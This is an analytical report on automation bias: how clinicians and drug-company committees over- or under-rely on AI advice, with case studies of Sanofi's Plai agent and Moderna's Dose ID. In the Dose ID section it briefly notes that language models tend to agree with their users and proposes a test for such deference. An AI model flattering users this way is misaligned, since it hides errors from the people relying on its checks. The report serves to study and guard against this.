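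Experience protected people better against wrong recommendations in two smaller studies. In one, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI tool had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the tool and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on 30 readings.

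In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians reviewed children's records with and without a diagnostic tool. When the tool was wrong, fully trained clinicians were still right 67% of the time and trainees were never right, though the reported percentages imply that trainees received wrong advice on only four decisions. Perhaps more worrying, the clinicians' confidence was high whether the tool was right or wrong.

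### How advice changes a judgement

Suppose a chemist opens a report in which software has ranked a compound first for safety. The ranking appears before the test results, so the chemist reads the results expecting the compound to be safe and may dismiss a borderline sign of liver damage as noise. The chemist might have taken the same sign as confirmation of a safety problem if the software had ranked the compound last.

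Software can also shape how experts see a problem by not flagging something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. This is an omission error, and a chemist could make a similar one by never looking at the compounds that the software left off its list.

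Accepting a recommendation is also much easier than checking it. To check the ranking, the chemist has to find the original data and perhaps order another test. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who lack the time or attention for a task tend to accept a model's output without verifying it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to confirm independently. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

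Ease of checking may also explain why AI works so well in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests this kind of help works because a radiologist can check a flagged spot just by looking at it, though nobody has tested that explanation directly. Very little AI output in drug development is as easy to check.

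A run of correct answers can then persuade the chemist to check less. This is sensible up to a point, but a short run is weak evidence of reliability. A tool that is wrong one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting ten answers in a row right. The effect of a good record is also less certain than it seems. Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist the ten correct suggestions, so they had no comparison group without them. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review on Alzheimer's disease, describes a study that varied whether physicians saw right or wrong suggestions first. The order did not affect how readily they accepted later ones.

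People who rely on a tool for months may also become worse at checking it. Sánchez reports that when 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods with no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

Finally, a language model can write a persuasive case for its answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point to its confident tone, tidy structure and citations, which they call "expert mimicry". Polish in a colleague's report is some evidence of care, because careful writing takes time, but a language model produces it in seconds whether its answer is right or wrong.

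Experts also accept wrong recommendations from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice either from an AI system or, supposedly, from a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. A confident consultant can mislead a drug company in the same way, but software can give the company thousands of recommendations in an afternoon.

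### Sources that look like proof

Citations should help experts catch wrong recommendations, because they let a reader check the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer given by CORA, a language-model assistant that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The invitation to the study did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

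The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The ratio of corrected errors to new ones could easily have been worse even as average accuracy rose. Physicians switched 64% of the time when CORA was right and they were wrong, and gave up the right answer 35% of the time when CORA was wrong and they were right. If physicians who are right 70% of the time behaved this way with a less accurate tool, one that is right only 60% of the time and errs independently of them, they would correct about 116 errors and make 99 new ones in 1,000 decisions. Average accuracy would still rise by almost two points, and a manager watching only the average would conclude that the tool was helping.

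Whether physicians followed CORA depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported it:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were very good at resisting wrong answers with no apparent support, but poor at resisting those that came with a relevant-looking passage. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. For example, a model that recommends a drug target could cite a genuine paper showing that the protein is unusually active in patients, but the paper wouldn't show that blocking the protein helps anyone.

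The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 66% of the time when they didn't. In the 144 disagreements in the left-hand column of the table, always siding with CORA would have produced 121 right answers, compared with the physicians' 101. Following CORA in those cases hardly counts as over-reliance, and "false reliance" in the paper's title is a little strong. The more serious problem is that the 23 wrong answers with apparent support looked just like the 121 right ones, so the physicians' checking did little to catch them.

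These figures are also imprecise. The 35% has a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The physicians themselves judged the sources, and randomly assigning good and bad citations would have made a stronger experiment. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking again.

### Deliberately wrong advice from a language model

A randomized trial gives firmer evidence that wrong advice causes errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the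 six recommendations.

Physicians who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8 to 20). The second group received flawed advice on only half of its cases, so its scores on those cases were probably about 28 points lower. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

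The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

### When experts ignore good advice

People also reject advice they should take. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little.

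Under-reliance led to more errors than over-reliance in Chanda and colleagues' study too, despite its title. Physicians gave up a correct answer 17 times when CORA was wrong, but failed to adopt CORA's correct answer 61 times. By the study's counts, CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians with its help.

Ibrahim and colleagues list a system's past mistakes, overconfidence in one's own ability, and discomfort with automation as causes of this algorithm aversion. Expertise may make it worse. Leroy and colleagues cite research in which non-experts preferred an algorithm's judgement and experts did not. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers talked through their work as they used AI. Eleven never developed stable trust in a tool and kept verifying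 its output, and participants tended to use AI only for low-stakes tasks such as background reading.

By contrast, *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports more over-reliance on one system (23.9%) than aversion to its correct output (4.6%). However, it counted physicians as trusting an answer if they ranked it first for reliance, which measures preferences more than decisions.

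One difference between the studies is when people saw the advice. The radiologists saw a suggested grade along with each mammogram and mostly followed it. CORA's users committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and they rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

### Which remedies help

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the effect of answering before seeing AI advice on 240 trainee teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer was correct only if both matched the choices of an expert panel. One group recorded an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations contained a plausible error, such as concluding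 that a quiet pupil was not engaged when the pupil's notes and finished work suggested otherwise.

| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct, with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, teachers who judged first did about as well as those without AI, while teachers who saw the advice first did clearly worse. When the advice was good, judging first seemed to lower performance by only about one point. If the table's estimates are right, judging first improves results overall when more than about 6% of recommendations are wrong. But the one-point loss is uncertain. The data would also fit a loss of around 12 points, in which case judging first would help overall only if more than 40% of recommendations were wrong.

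Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation only partly protects experts from accepting a wrong one. CORA's users did this and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. But it takes little effort and has better experimental support than the alternatives. *Your Brain on AI*, a conference paper by Gadiko, an employee of the trial-software company Saama, recommends that staff interpret trial data themselves before asking an AI system to challenge or extend their interpretation. The paper has no data of its own, but Yan's results are consistent with its recommendation.

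A second remedy is to show how uncertain the tool is. According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output. Leroy and colleagues cite research in which uncertainty cues helped people decide when to trust a prediction. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a version for physicians that combines the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

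Such a display is only as reliable as the confidence estimates behind it, and a green light on a wrong answer may leave a chemist worse off than no light would. Ibrahim and colleagues say that current language models can't reliably express their own uncertainty, and the models in Koyun's test of trial forecasts were overconfident.

Explanations have often failed to help people judge whether an AI recommendation is right. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an AI system, made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses. They also cite an experiment with non-experts in which citations raised trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Sánchez adds that software usually constructs an explanation after the prediction, as an approximation, and that two methods can give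 contradictory explanations of the same output. An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the recommendation easier to check. For a toxicity prediction, it could list the most similar compounds in the training data with their measured toxicity, which a chemist could look up and dispute.

Twenty hours of training did not keep the physicians in Pakistan from accepting wrong recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. Training could also help people accept more good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had AI training or a workflow designed for collaboration.

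### From clinicians to drug developers

A limited search found no experiment that gave medicinal chemists, trial designers or drug-company managers wrong AI advice and measured how often they followed it. The studies of chemists are small and address other questions. *MolecularCanvas* (2026) and *HALO* (2026) each present a tool for designing molecules. The first drew on interviews with six chemists about their work, and the second on interviews with five. *Supporting Medicinal Chemists in Iterative Hypothesis Generation for Drug Target Identification* (2025) divided ten chemists between a new AI tool and existing methods, to see whether the tool improved their ideas about targets and their confidence in them.

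*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) comes closest to testing why experts accept wrong AI recommendations. Four medicinal chemists each made 12 blinded comparisons between a molecule proposed by AI and a similar real compound, and did no better than chance at telling which was which. They also showed no preference for either kind when choosing candidates. With 48 answers in total, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the chemists may have had some slight ability to tell them apart. If they had none, chemists can't count on bad AI suggestions to look odd. But the chemists weren't told which molecule the software recommended, so the study can't show whether they would have deferred to the software.

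*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that automation bias is more common under time pressure. Findings from clinicians may therefore overstate the problem for drug companies, which can take weeks over a decision. But the extra time only helps if somebody uses it to check the recommendation, and committee members who read a two-page summary on the way to the meeting are under as much time pressure as a radiologist.

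In other respects, drug developers are probably worse placed than radiologists to catch a wrong recommendation. A radiologist can often learn from a biopsy within weeks whether a suspicious image was cancer, but a drug development manager may wait three years for a Phase II result and see only a few dozen in a career. Long experience may therefore protect managers less than it protected the senior radiologists. Managers also have no image to look at again. If people defer more when an answer is hard to confirm, managers would probably defer a great deal to a prediction about an untested target.

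The suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong 30% of the time. That is unrealistic for a screening tool, but it is close to the error rate of the best models that forecast trial results, so it is also less of an objection to applying the findings in drug development.

A group could catch errors that one person would miss. If each of five committee members independently has a 50% chance of accepting a wrong recommendation, the chance that all five accept it is about 3%. But members who have all read the same AI summary don't judge independently, and if it misleads them all in the same way, the chance is closer to 50%. Their judgments stay more independent if they write down their views before anyone sees the summary, which is one reason to be wary of opening a committee meeting with an AI recommendation.

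A company could measure its own chemists' reliance fairly quickly. It could take old compounds with known laboratory results, attach a recommendation to each, some deliberately wrong, and ask half of the chemists to judge each compound before seeing its recommendation. To detect a difference as large as Yan's, it would need about 150 wrongly advised decisions in each group, or 15 chemists with ten each, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar. Afterwards, the company would have to tell the chemists which recommendations were false. The same test is much harder to run on senior executives because even a large company has only a handful of people who make go/no-go decisions.

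## AI recommendations in company investment committees

Sanofi's senior executives already receive AI advice when they make go/no-go decisions. Nearly all the public information about this comes from the company or its former chief executive, Paul Hudson, so it is much more reliable on how Sanofi uses the advice than on how good the advice is.

### What Plai does

Sanofi built an app called Plai with the AI company Aily Labs. It launched Plai across the company mainly to combine internal data from different departments and let managers explore "what if" scenarios (Sanofi, 2023). More than 20,000 employees use it every day, according to IMD, a Swiss business school.

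Sanofi's *AI Across the R&D Value Chain* (2026) describes the role of the AI system Plai in the company's drug development decisions. Plai uses more than a billion data points from across the company to predict each programme's cost, trial enrolment time and probability of success. It then recommends which programmes to accelerate and which to stop, taking into account the probability of success, patients' unmet needs and the competition.

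Helen Merianos, who runs portfolio management for Sanofi's research division, says the AI tool Plai takes part in every governance meeting that decides whether a molecule advances. She compares it to a colleague filling an empty chair. According to *Smarter R&D Decisions with AI* (Petrosyan, 2025), she also said that a single AI platform replaced more than 100 Excel files.

Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *How Paul Hudson runs Sanofi's AI 'Fight Club'*, reports that under Hudson, Sanofi's drug development committee began its meetings with an AI agent's verdict on whether to move a drug into the next phase of trials. The agent's assessment also compares the drug with others in the pipeline and with other uses of the money. Hudson (2026), in *Sanofi CEO*, describes the same practice. Neither account names the agent, but it is almost certainly Plai.

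In McKinsey Quarterly's *Don't delegate the AI revolution*, Hudson says the agent gives "a pure yes or no" on a Phase III trial, although in his own article he says it also puts each decision in context. A committee can question context such as a comparison with other drugs, but it can do little with a bare "no" except accept or reject it.

### Why companies find it hard to stop projects

Sanofi's main argument for the agent is that it has no career at stake. Hudson told McKinsey Quarterly that a Phase III trial can cost $500 million and has a 30–35% chance of failure. He said an agent's verdict is more candid than the staff's because the agent has not been "wedded to the project for 11 years". In 2021, he had also walked into a meeting of 32 people whose leader told him they were deciding how not to give him their data.

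Researchers call the tendency to advance weak projects that should be stopped "progression bias". *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses the barriers to "quick-kill" strategies, which aim to stop failing projects before the expensive late trials. Companies sometimes apply to begin human trials despite unpromising data, according to The Medicine Maker, a trade magazine that interviewed Lendrem.

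Managers have an incentive to keep their projects going. A manager whose project stops may lose a team and have little to show for years of work. If the project continues, the manager gets perhaps three more years and may have changed jobs by the time it fails. DrugBaron, an industry blog, adds that companies often have little hard evidence when they decide, and that they face the same decision again each time new data arrive.

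Because committees review a project repeatedly, even a modest reluctance to stop it can have a large effect. Suppose a hopeless project goes through four reviews, each with a 60% chance of stopping it. It survives all four 2.6% of the time. If the committee's loyalty to the project lowers the chance of stopping it to 40% per review, it survives 13% of the time, five times as often.

The strength of the bias today is harder to judge. Chancellor's data suggest that companies now stop weak drugs sooner than before, and they can do so without AI. BloombergQuint's *Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge* describes Novartis cutting its research programmes by a fifth, years before Sanofi had an AI agent in its meetings. Continuing with a drug that will probably fail can also be right if success would be valuable enough, and a committee too eager to stop projects will lose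 good drugs.

An AI agent's forecasts can be biased even though it has no career at stake. Plai uses Sanofi's internal data, which probably include plans and estimates written by the project teams. If those teams are optimistic about how fast they can enrol patients, the forecast may also be optimistic. An error has no consequences for the agent, but Aily Labs and the executives who championed it have an interest in its reputation.

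Sanofi's second argument is that people can debate Plai. Merianos told Petrosyan's audience that the aim was "making the room smarter" rather than getting the right answer. This is a good reason to use even a fairly inaccurate tool, as long as people do challenge it. But if an agent changes its forecast after an objection, the committee can't easily tell whether the objection contained useful information or the agent would have changed its forecast after any objection. The committee could test this by raising a few objections that it knows to be false.

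Sanofi says that humans are always in the loop. Hudson told McKinsey Quarterly that staff can ignore the agent's recommendation, which he compared to a route from the navigation app Waze. But a Phase III committee waits about three years to learn whether a recommendation was good, while a driver usually finds out within the hour. Freedom to ignore advice is also weak protection, since the radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram grades were free to reject them.

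### The missing track record

Sanofi does not appear to have published figures on how often Plai's go/no-go advice is right, whether its probabilities are calibrated, or how often committees overrule it. Hudson told Edgecliffe-Johnson that AI was better than Sanofi's people at predicting what would happen next, but gave no numbers. He also said, "I have no interest in AI and I don't understand it." An executive can use a tool sensibly without knowing how it works, but a record of its past accuracy then matters more.

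The public accuracy figures measure other tasks, so they don't show whether Plai can tell a drug that will pass Phase III from one that will fail. Sanofi says Plai can predict 80% of stock disruptions in its supply chain. That figure is incomplete without a false alarm rate, because a system that warned about every product would predict 100% of disruptions. In Fortune (2024), Hudson claimed more than 80% accuracy for the models Sanofi uses to discover small-molecule drugs. *How Sanofi Deploys AI at Scale to Transform Medicine Journey* (Potter, 2026) gives over 95% for a tool that reviews scientific literature.

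According to Fortune (2024), Hudson has warned that executives often overstate how their companies use AI, and thinks they need to be "more sophisticated" in how they "calibrate the AI". He may not have meant calibration in the statistical sense.

A higher success rate would not prove that the agent works. Hudson told McKinsey Quarterly that raising the chance of success in Phase III from 70% to 80% would be incredible. Suppose a company has 80 programmes, of which 56 would succeed. An agent that stops ten of the failures leaves 56 successes in 70 trials, or 80%. An agent that stops 16 failures and 24 good drugs leaves 32 successes in 40 trials, also 80%. At $500 million per trial, the second agent saves $15 billion more than the first but loses 24 more good drugs, so it is worse if each of those drugs is worth more than $625 million. A drug with a 70% chance of success must be worth over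 $714 million to justify a $500 million trial, so the second agent is worse whenever the trials were worth running.

Sanofi's recent failures don't settle the question either, because no public source shows what Plai recommended for the drugs involved. Fierce Biotech's *Sanofi's new CEO 'looking deeply' at late-stage pipeline as clinical clearout continues* lists the failures of amlitelimab in asthma, balinatunfib in psoriasis, and itepekimab in one of two Phase III trials in lung disease. Sanofi says Plai guided Phase III trials in atopic dermatitis by forecasting how they would progress. These were probably trials of amlitelimab, which Sanofi dropped for that disease in July 2026. But Plai could have forecast the trials' progress accurately without predicting whether the drug would work.

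Outsiders cannot tell whether Sanofi over-relies on Plai, because neither the tool's accuracy nor its influence on decisions is public. The company may have good internal records and commercial reasons to keep them private.

### How the advice could distort a decision

Sanofi has described parts of its meetings, but no published study has measured how Plai affects them. The risks below are inferences from those descriptions.

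The clearest risk comes from opening the meeting with the agent's assessment, because people tend to stay too close to the first number they hear, a bias called anchoring. Suppose five committee members privately put a drug's chance of success at 16%, 18%, 20%, 28% and 34%, and the programme is worth funding if that chance is above 25%. Without the agent's forecast, three of them would vote to stop. If the forecast is 45% and everyone moves a third of the way towards it, the lowest estimate becomes about 26%, and the committee votes unanimously to advance.

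It is sensible for committee members to move their estimates towards an accurate forecast, but moving further than its accuracy justifies is anchoring. When a meeting opens with the forecast, nobody has written down an earlier estimate, so nobody can tell how far the others moved. In Yan's study, trainee teachers also did worse with misleading advice when they saw it before making their own judgement.

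Hudson's practice is defensible. Every meeting has to start with something, often a presentation from the team that wants the money. Replacing the team's 60% with the agent's 45% could improve decisions even if it anchors everybody. Members would still do better to form a view before hearing either number.

A second risk is that several inputs come from one system. Plai predicts costs, enrolment times and probabilities of success, and Merianos says Sanofi uses AI to improve "all inputs" to each decision. An error in shared data, such as an overestimate of how many suitable patients exist, could make both the cost estimate too low and the predicted launch date too early. In the example below, each of the three inputs is 20% too favourable.

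| | True figures | System's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 10% | 12% |
| Value of success | $400 million | $480 million |
| Cost of going ahead | $60 million | $48 million |
| Expected gain or loss | −$20 million | +$9.6 million |

Each of these errors alone would leave the expected value negative, and the committee would correctly stop the programme, but together they reverse the decision. Estimates from three separate departments could also all be wrong, but their errors would sometimes cancel out.

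Merianos also says that research meetings used to focus on validating the data, and that automating the inputs now leaves more time for strategy. She presents this as a benefit, and it may well be if someone else checks the inputs before the meeting. Otherwise, the committee has given up the discussion most likely to reveal an error like the one in the table.

Teams may also learn to write proposals that get higher scores from the AI. Hudson told Edgecliffe-Johnson that employees are "raising their games" because they don't want AI agents to judge them harshly. Some of the changes are surely real improvements. Petrosyan describes a team that redesigned a study using real-world data, which let Sanofi pay for both the study and a market expansion within the same budget. Other changes might raise the score without helping the drug. For example, public success predictors partly rely on where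 a trial takes place, so a team facing a similar model could raise its score by moving some sites to another country.

Sanofi gives both project teams and decision-makers access to Plai, which makes it easier for a team to score many versions of a trial plan and show the committee only the best one. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that are all equally good, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will look about nine points better than it is, on average. Similar plans would probably share much of the same error, which would make the effect smaller, but a committee that sees only the winning version can't correct for it.

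### Sanofi after Hudson

Sanofi announced on 12 February 2026 that its board would not renew Hudson's mandate as a director, and his tenure ended five days later, according to BioCentury's *Incoming Sanofi CEO Garijo will need to hunt for growth drivers* (2026). Fierce Biotech reports that the company pushed him out after a series of drug pipeline setbacks, and does not link his departure to Plai. Belén Garijo took over as CEO on 29 April.

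A week after Hudson left, Sanofi published its account of Plai's use in governance meetings, so the company did not drop the tool with his departure. Sanofi has not said publicly whether meetings under Garijo still open with Plai's assessment. In July 2026, Potter described another Sanofi platform, FUSION, without mentioning Plai. FUSION simulates trials and forecasts safety and efficacy for go/no-go decisions. Sanofi also continues to buy AI. Its new five-year agreement with Owkin, a French AI company, covers agents meant to improve decisions throughout drug development, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Sanofi and Owkin partner to develop next-generation biopharma AI agents*.

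Garijo has described her own approach without mentioning AI. She told journalists that before a drug moves from Phase II to Phase III, she wants a realistic view of its potential and data that justify the investment. In July 2026 Sanofi announced it had dropped balinatunfib and itepekimab. The same month it suspended a Phase II trial of another drug as part of her portfolio review, according to BioPharm International's *Sanofi Pauses Phase 2 Trial of Monoclonal Antibody SAR445399* (2026). Like the agent, a new chief executive has no 11-year attachment to these projects, so changing a project's reviewers may achieve some of what Hudson wanted from the agent.

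It is unclear how many other large companies do something similar. Buntz (2026) reports in *Q&A* that AstraZeneca has a three-year licence for Owkin's platform, but there is no public evidence that AstraZeneca's investment committees use it. Fierce Biotech's *Sanofi expands AI capabilities, investing $294M to scale Toronto hub* describes large AI projects at Merck, Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Roche, mostly for research, manufacturing and everyday office work. Merianos says many companies are not yet using AI in governance on Sanofi's scale. She may be right, but companies have little reason to publicise how their committees work.

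### Who answers for the decision

Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist at Santa Clara University, claims in *AI And Drug Development Decisions* that no drug company has appointed an executive solely accountable for AI-driven drug decisions. Hayes-Mota gives no evidence for this, and confirming it would mean checking every company.

Judging by its public job descriptions, Sanofi fits the claim. Emmanuel Frenehard, the chief digital officer, oversees all the company's technology, including AI and data, according to Computer Weekly's *Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer, Sanofi*. Paulo Fontoura, who became head of pharmaceutical research and development in September, runs everything from early research to regulatory affairs and reports to Garijo, according to Sanofi (2026). Frenehard discusses the company's AI oversight board in Pharmaceutical Executive's *AI as Reinvention* (2026).

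But creating the missing job would probably be a mistake. Its holder would answer for drug programs that somebody else runs, and managers could escape responsibility for a bad decision by blaming AI. It makes more sense for the head of research to answer for every go/no-go decision, with or without AI, and for the digital chief to answer for the accuracy of the forecasts. Hayes-Mota's other proposals work with this arrangement. He wants a named person to review and sign off each AI-assisted decision, and boards to ask whether the company tracks the recommendations that staff override.

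Sanofi's stated principles are less specific. Sanofi's *All in on AI, Accountable to Outcomes* (2024) says that a human is always accountable for an AI system's outcomes. Its head of data and AI strategy, Dimitrije Jankovic, says in CDO Magazine's *Accelerating Miracles* (2025) that developers and users are each individually accountable. It is still unclear who is accountable when ten committee members follow a wrong forecast. The members can blame the forecast, and its developers can reply that nobody had to follow it. Merianos seems aware of this problem. She says Sanofi learned from the McLaren Racing team to be clear about who has "the 'D'", meaning the decision.

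By May 2024, Sanofi had put about 50 AI systems through a standard risk assessment, and a special panel had reviewed about 20 uses. Its example of a high-risk use is software that diagnoses skin cancer. Sanofi does not say how it classified Plai, or whether it keeps decision records for Plai like those it describes for Turing, a tool for sales representatives. A process built around direct harm to patients could easily underrate the risk of a portfolio tool, even though wrongly stopping a drug's development may deprive thousands of people of a treatment.

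Managers can also use AI advice to deflect criticism of their decisions. A director who wants to stop a colleague's project can point to the agent's forecast and avoid a personal quarrel, which may help to overcome progression bias. But a director who follows a bad forecast without checking it can deflect criticism in the same way.

### A meeting procedure that would test the advice

A committee could keep the agent's advice and still find out how good it is. The following procedure mostly requires people to write things down in a different order:

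1. Before the meeting, the portfolio office logs the agent's forecast and the definition of success it refers to. The project team reports how many versions of its plan it ran through the agent.
2. Committee members read the evidence without seeing the agent's recommendation. Each one writes down a probability of success, a provisional vote and the main reason for it.
3. The chair reveals all the members' estimates together, followed by the agent's.
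4. The committee discusses the largest disagreements first. Someone outside the project team checks the data behind them and recalculates the programme's value with at least one estimate from outside the system.
5. Members write down their final probabilities. A named executive makes the decision and records the reasons, whether or not it matches the agent's recommendation.

These records would show how much influence the agent has. Suppose the members' average estimate is 20% at first, the agent's is 45%, and the final average is 35%. The committee has moved 15 of the 25 points towards the agent, a weight of 0.6. If both forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the agent is

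committee's error variance ÷ (committee's error variance + agent's error variance).

A weight of 0.6 is therefore right only if the committee's error variance is one and a half times the agent's. The committee may have changed its estimate during the discussion for other reasons, such as a new fact about a competitor, and the written reasons would help to show this. But a committee relies too much on an agent with no track record if it regularly gives it a weight of 0.6, and too little on an agent with years of accurate forecasts if it still gives it almost no weight.

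A Phase II result takes almost three years, but a company can compare forecasts of enrolment and cost with actual figures within months. Accurate enrolment forecasts would not validate the probabilities of success, but persistently optimistic ones would be a useful early warning, because the launch date, and so the value of the drug, depends on enrolment.

The second step would be difficult at Sanofi, where committee members can presumably open Plai on their own phones the night before a meeting. The portfolio office could withhold only the recommendation and the probability of success until members have submitted their estimates. Members would also need to trust that nobody will use their written estimates against them, or they will give safe ones.

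The procedure is weakest when the committee follows the agent's advice to stop, because the drug then has no result to compare with the forecast. The portfolio office could at least keep a list of stopped programmes and check every year whether a competitor has succeeded with the same target in the same disease. A competitor's success wouldn't prove that Sanofi's molecule would have worked, but several such cases would be a good reason to give the agent's "stop" recommendations less weight.

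## AI advice in clinical trials, safety reporting and regulatory review

A bad forecast given to an investment committee wastes money or stops a good drug. Bad advice about a trial dose, a biopsy or a side-effect report can affect patients sooner, because the next person to act on it may be treating them. The public evidence in these areas consists mostly of errors that somebody caught in time and plausible risks that nobody has yet observed. No injury appears to have been traced to AI advice so far, although an injury caused by a missed warning would be hard to trace.

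### Choosing a vaccine dose

Vaccine developers usually choose a dose by giving groups of volunteers different amounts and measuring their antibodies and side effects. Too little gives weak protection, and too much causes more fevers and sore arms for little extra benefit. Choosing the wrong dose can cause a product to fail in trials, according to The Wall Street Journal's *At Moderna, OpenAI's GPTs Are Changing Almost Everything* (2024).

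Moderna, the American vaccine maker, built Dose ID, a customised version of ChatGPT (a "GPT"), to help evaluate vaccine doses. After the clinical team selects a dose, Dose ID analyses the trial data against standard dose-selection criteria. It produces a rationale, charts and references to its sources, according to BioSpace's *Moderna Among Companies Partnering With OpenAI to Boost AI Efforts*. The company's announcement, which the patient group Global Genes carried, describes a review "led by humans" before the vaccine enters late-stage trials.

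Dose ID's intended role in the decision is less clear. BioPharma Dive describes it as a way to verify the team's choice, but also quotes Moderna's head of clinical development, Meklit Workneh, saying that it "makes an optimal dose recommendation from thousands of pages of data". If the team chooses a dose before seeing the tool's recommendation, it has the protection that helped Yan's trainee teachers resist misleading advice.

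OpenAI called Dose ID a pilot that Moderna was still developing and validating. Moderna does not appear to have published figures on how often the tool's results are correct. On that evidence, it would be reasonable to use the tool's charts to look for something the team had overlooked, but skipping another check because the tool's output matched the team's conclusion would be over-reliance.

The value of a second opinion depends on how often it catches bad choices. Suppose teams choose the wrong dose in 10 of 100 programmes, and a checking tool flags six of those ten and nine of the 90 right ones. It approves the other 85 doses, of which four are wrong, so an approved dose has about a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before the check. A tool that approved whatever the team proposed would leave the chance of error at 10% but make the teams more confident. This is a realistic concern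 because language models often lean towards agreeing with their users.

Moderna could test whether Dose ID defers to its users by giving it data from old trials and presenting a dose that later turned out to be wrong as the team's choice. The trials would have to be unpublished, since ChatGPT's training data almost certainly includes the 100-microgram dose used in Moderna's first COVID-19 vaccine.

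No public report links Dose ID to a wrong dose, so the danger here is only a plausible risk.

### Reading liver biopsies

AIM-NASH, a tool for scoring liver biopsies, has far better published evidence. Its developer, the Boston company PathAI, designed it for trials in MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. (The disease used to be called NASH, hence the tool's name.)

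A pathologist scores four features in a thin slice of liver. Fat and inflammation each get 0 to 3, and ballooning, a swelling of damaged liver cells, gets 0 to 2. These three scores add up to an activity score between 0 and 8. Scarring, or fibrosis, is scored separately from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis). Trials commonly admit patients with an activity score of at least 4 and fibrosis at stage 2 or 3. At the end of the trial, pathologists score a second biopsy, and a patient may count as a success if fibrosis has improved by one stage without the rest of the disease getting worse.

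One point can therefore decide whether a patient enters the trial and whether the drug appears to have helped them. Pathologists often differ by a point. In PathAI's studies, two pathologists reading the same slide gave the same inflammation score 45% of the time and the same fibrosis stage 62% of the time.

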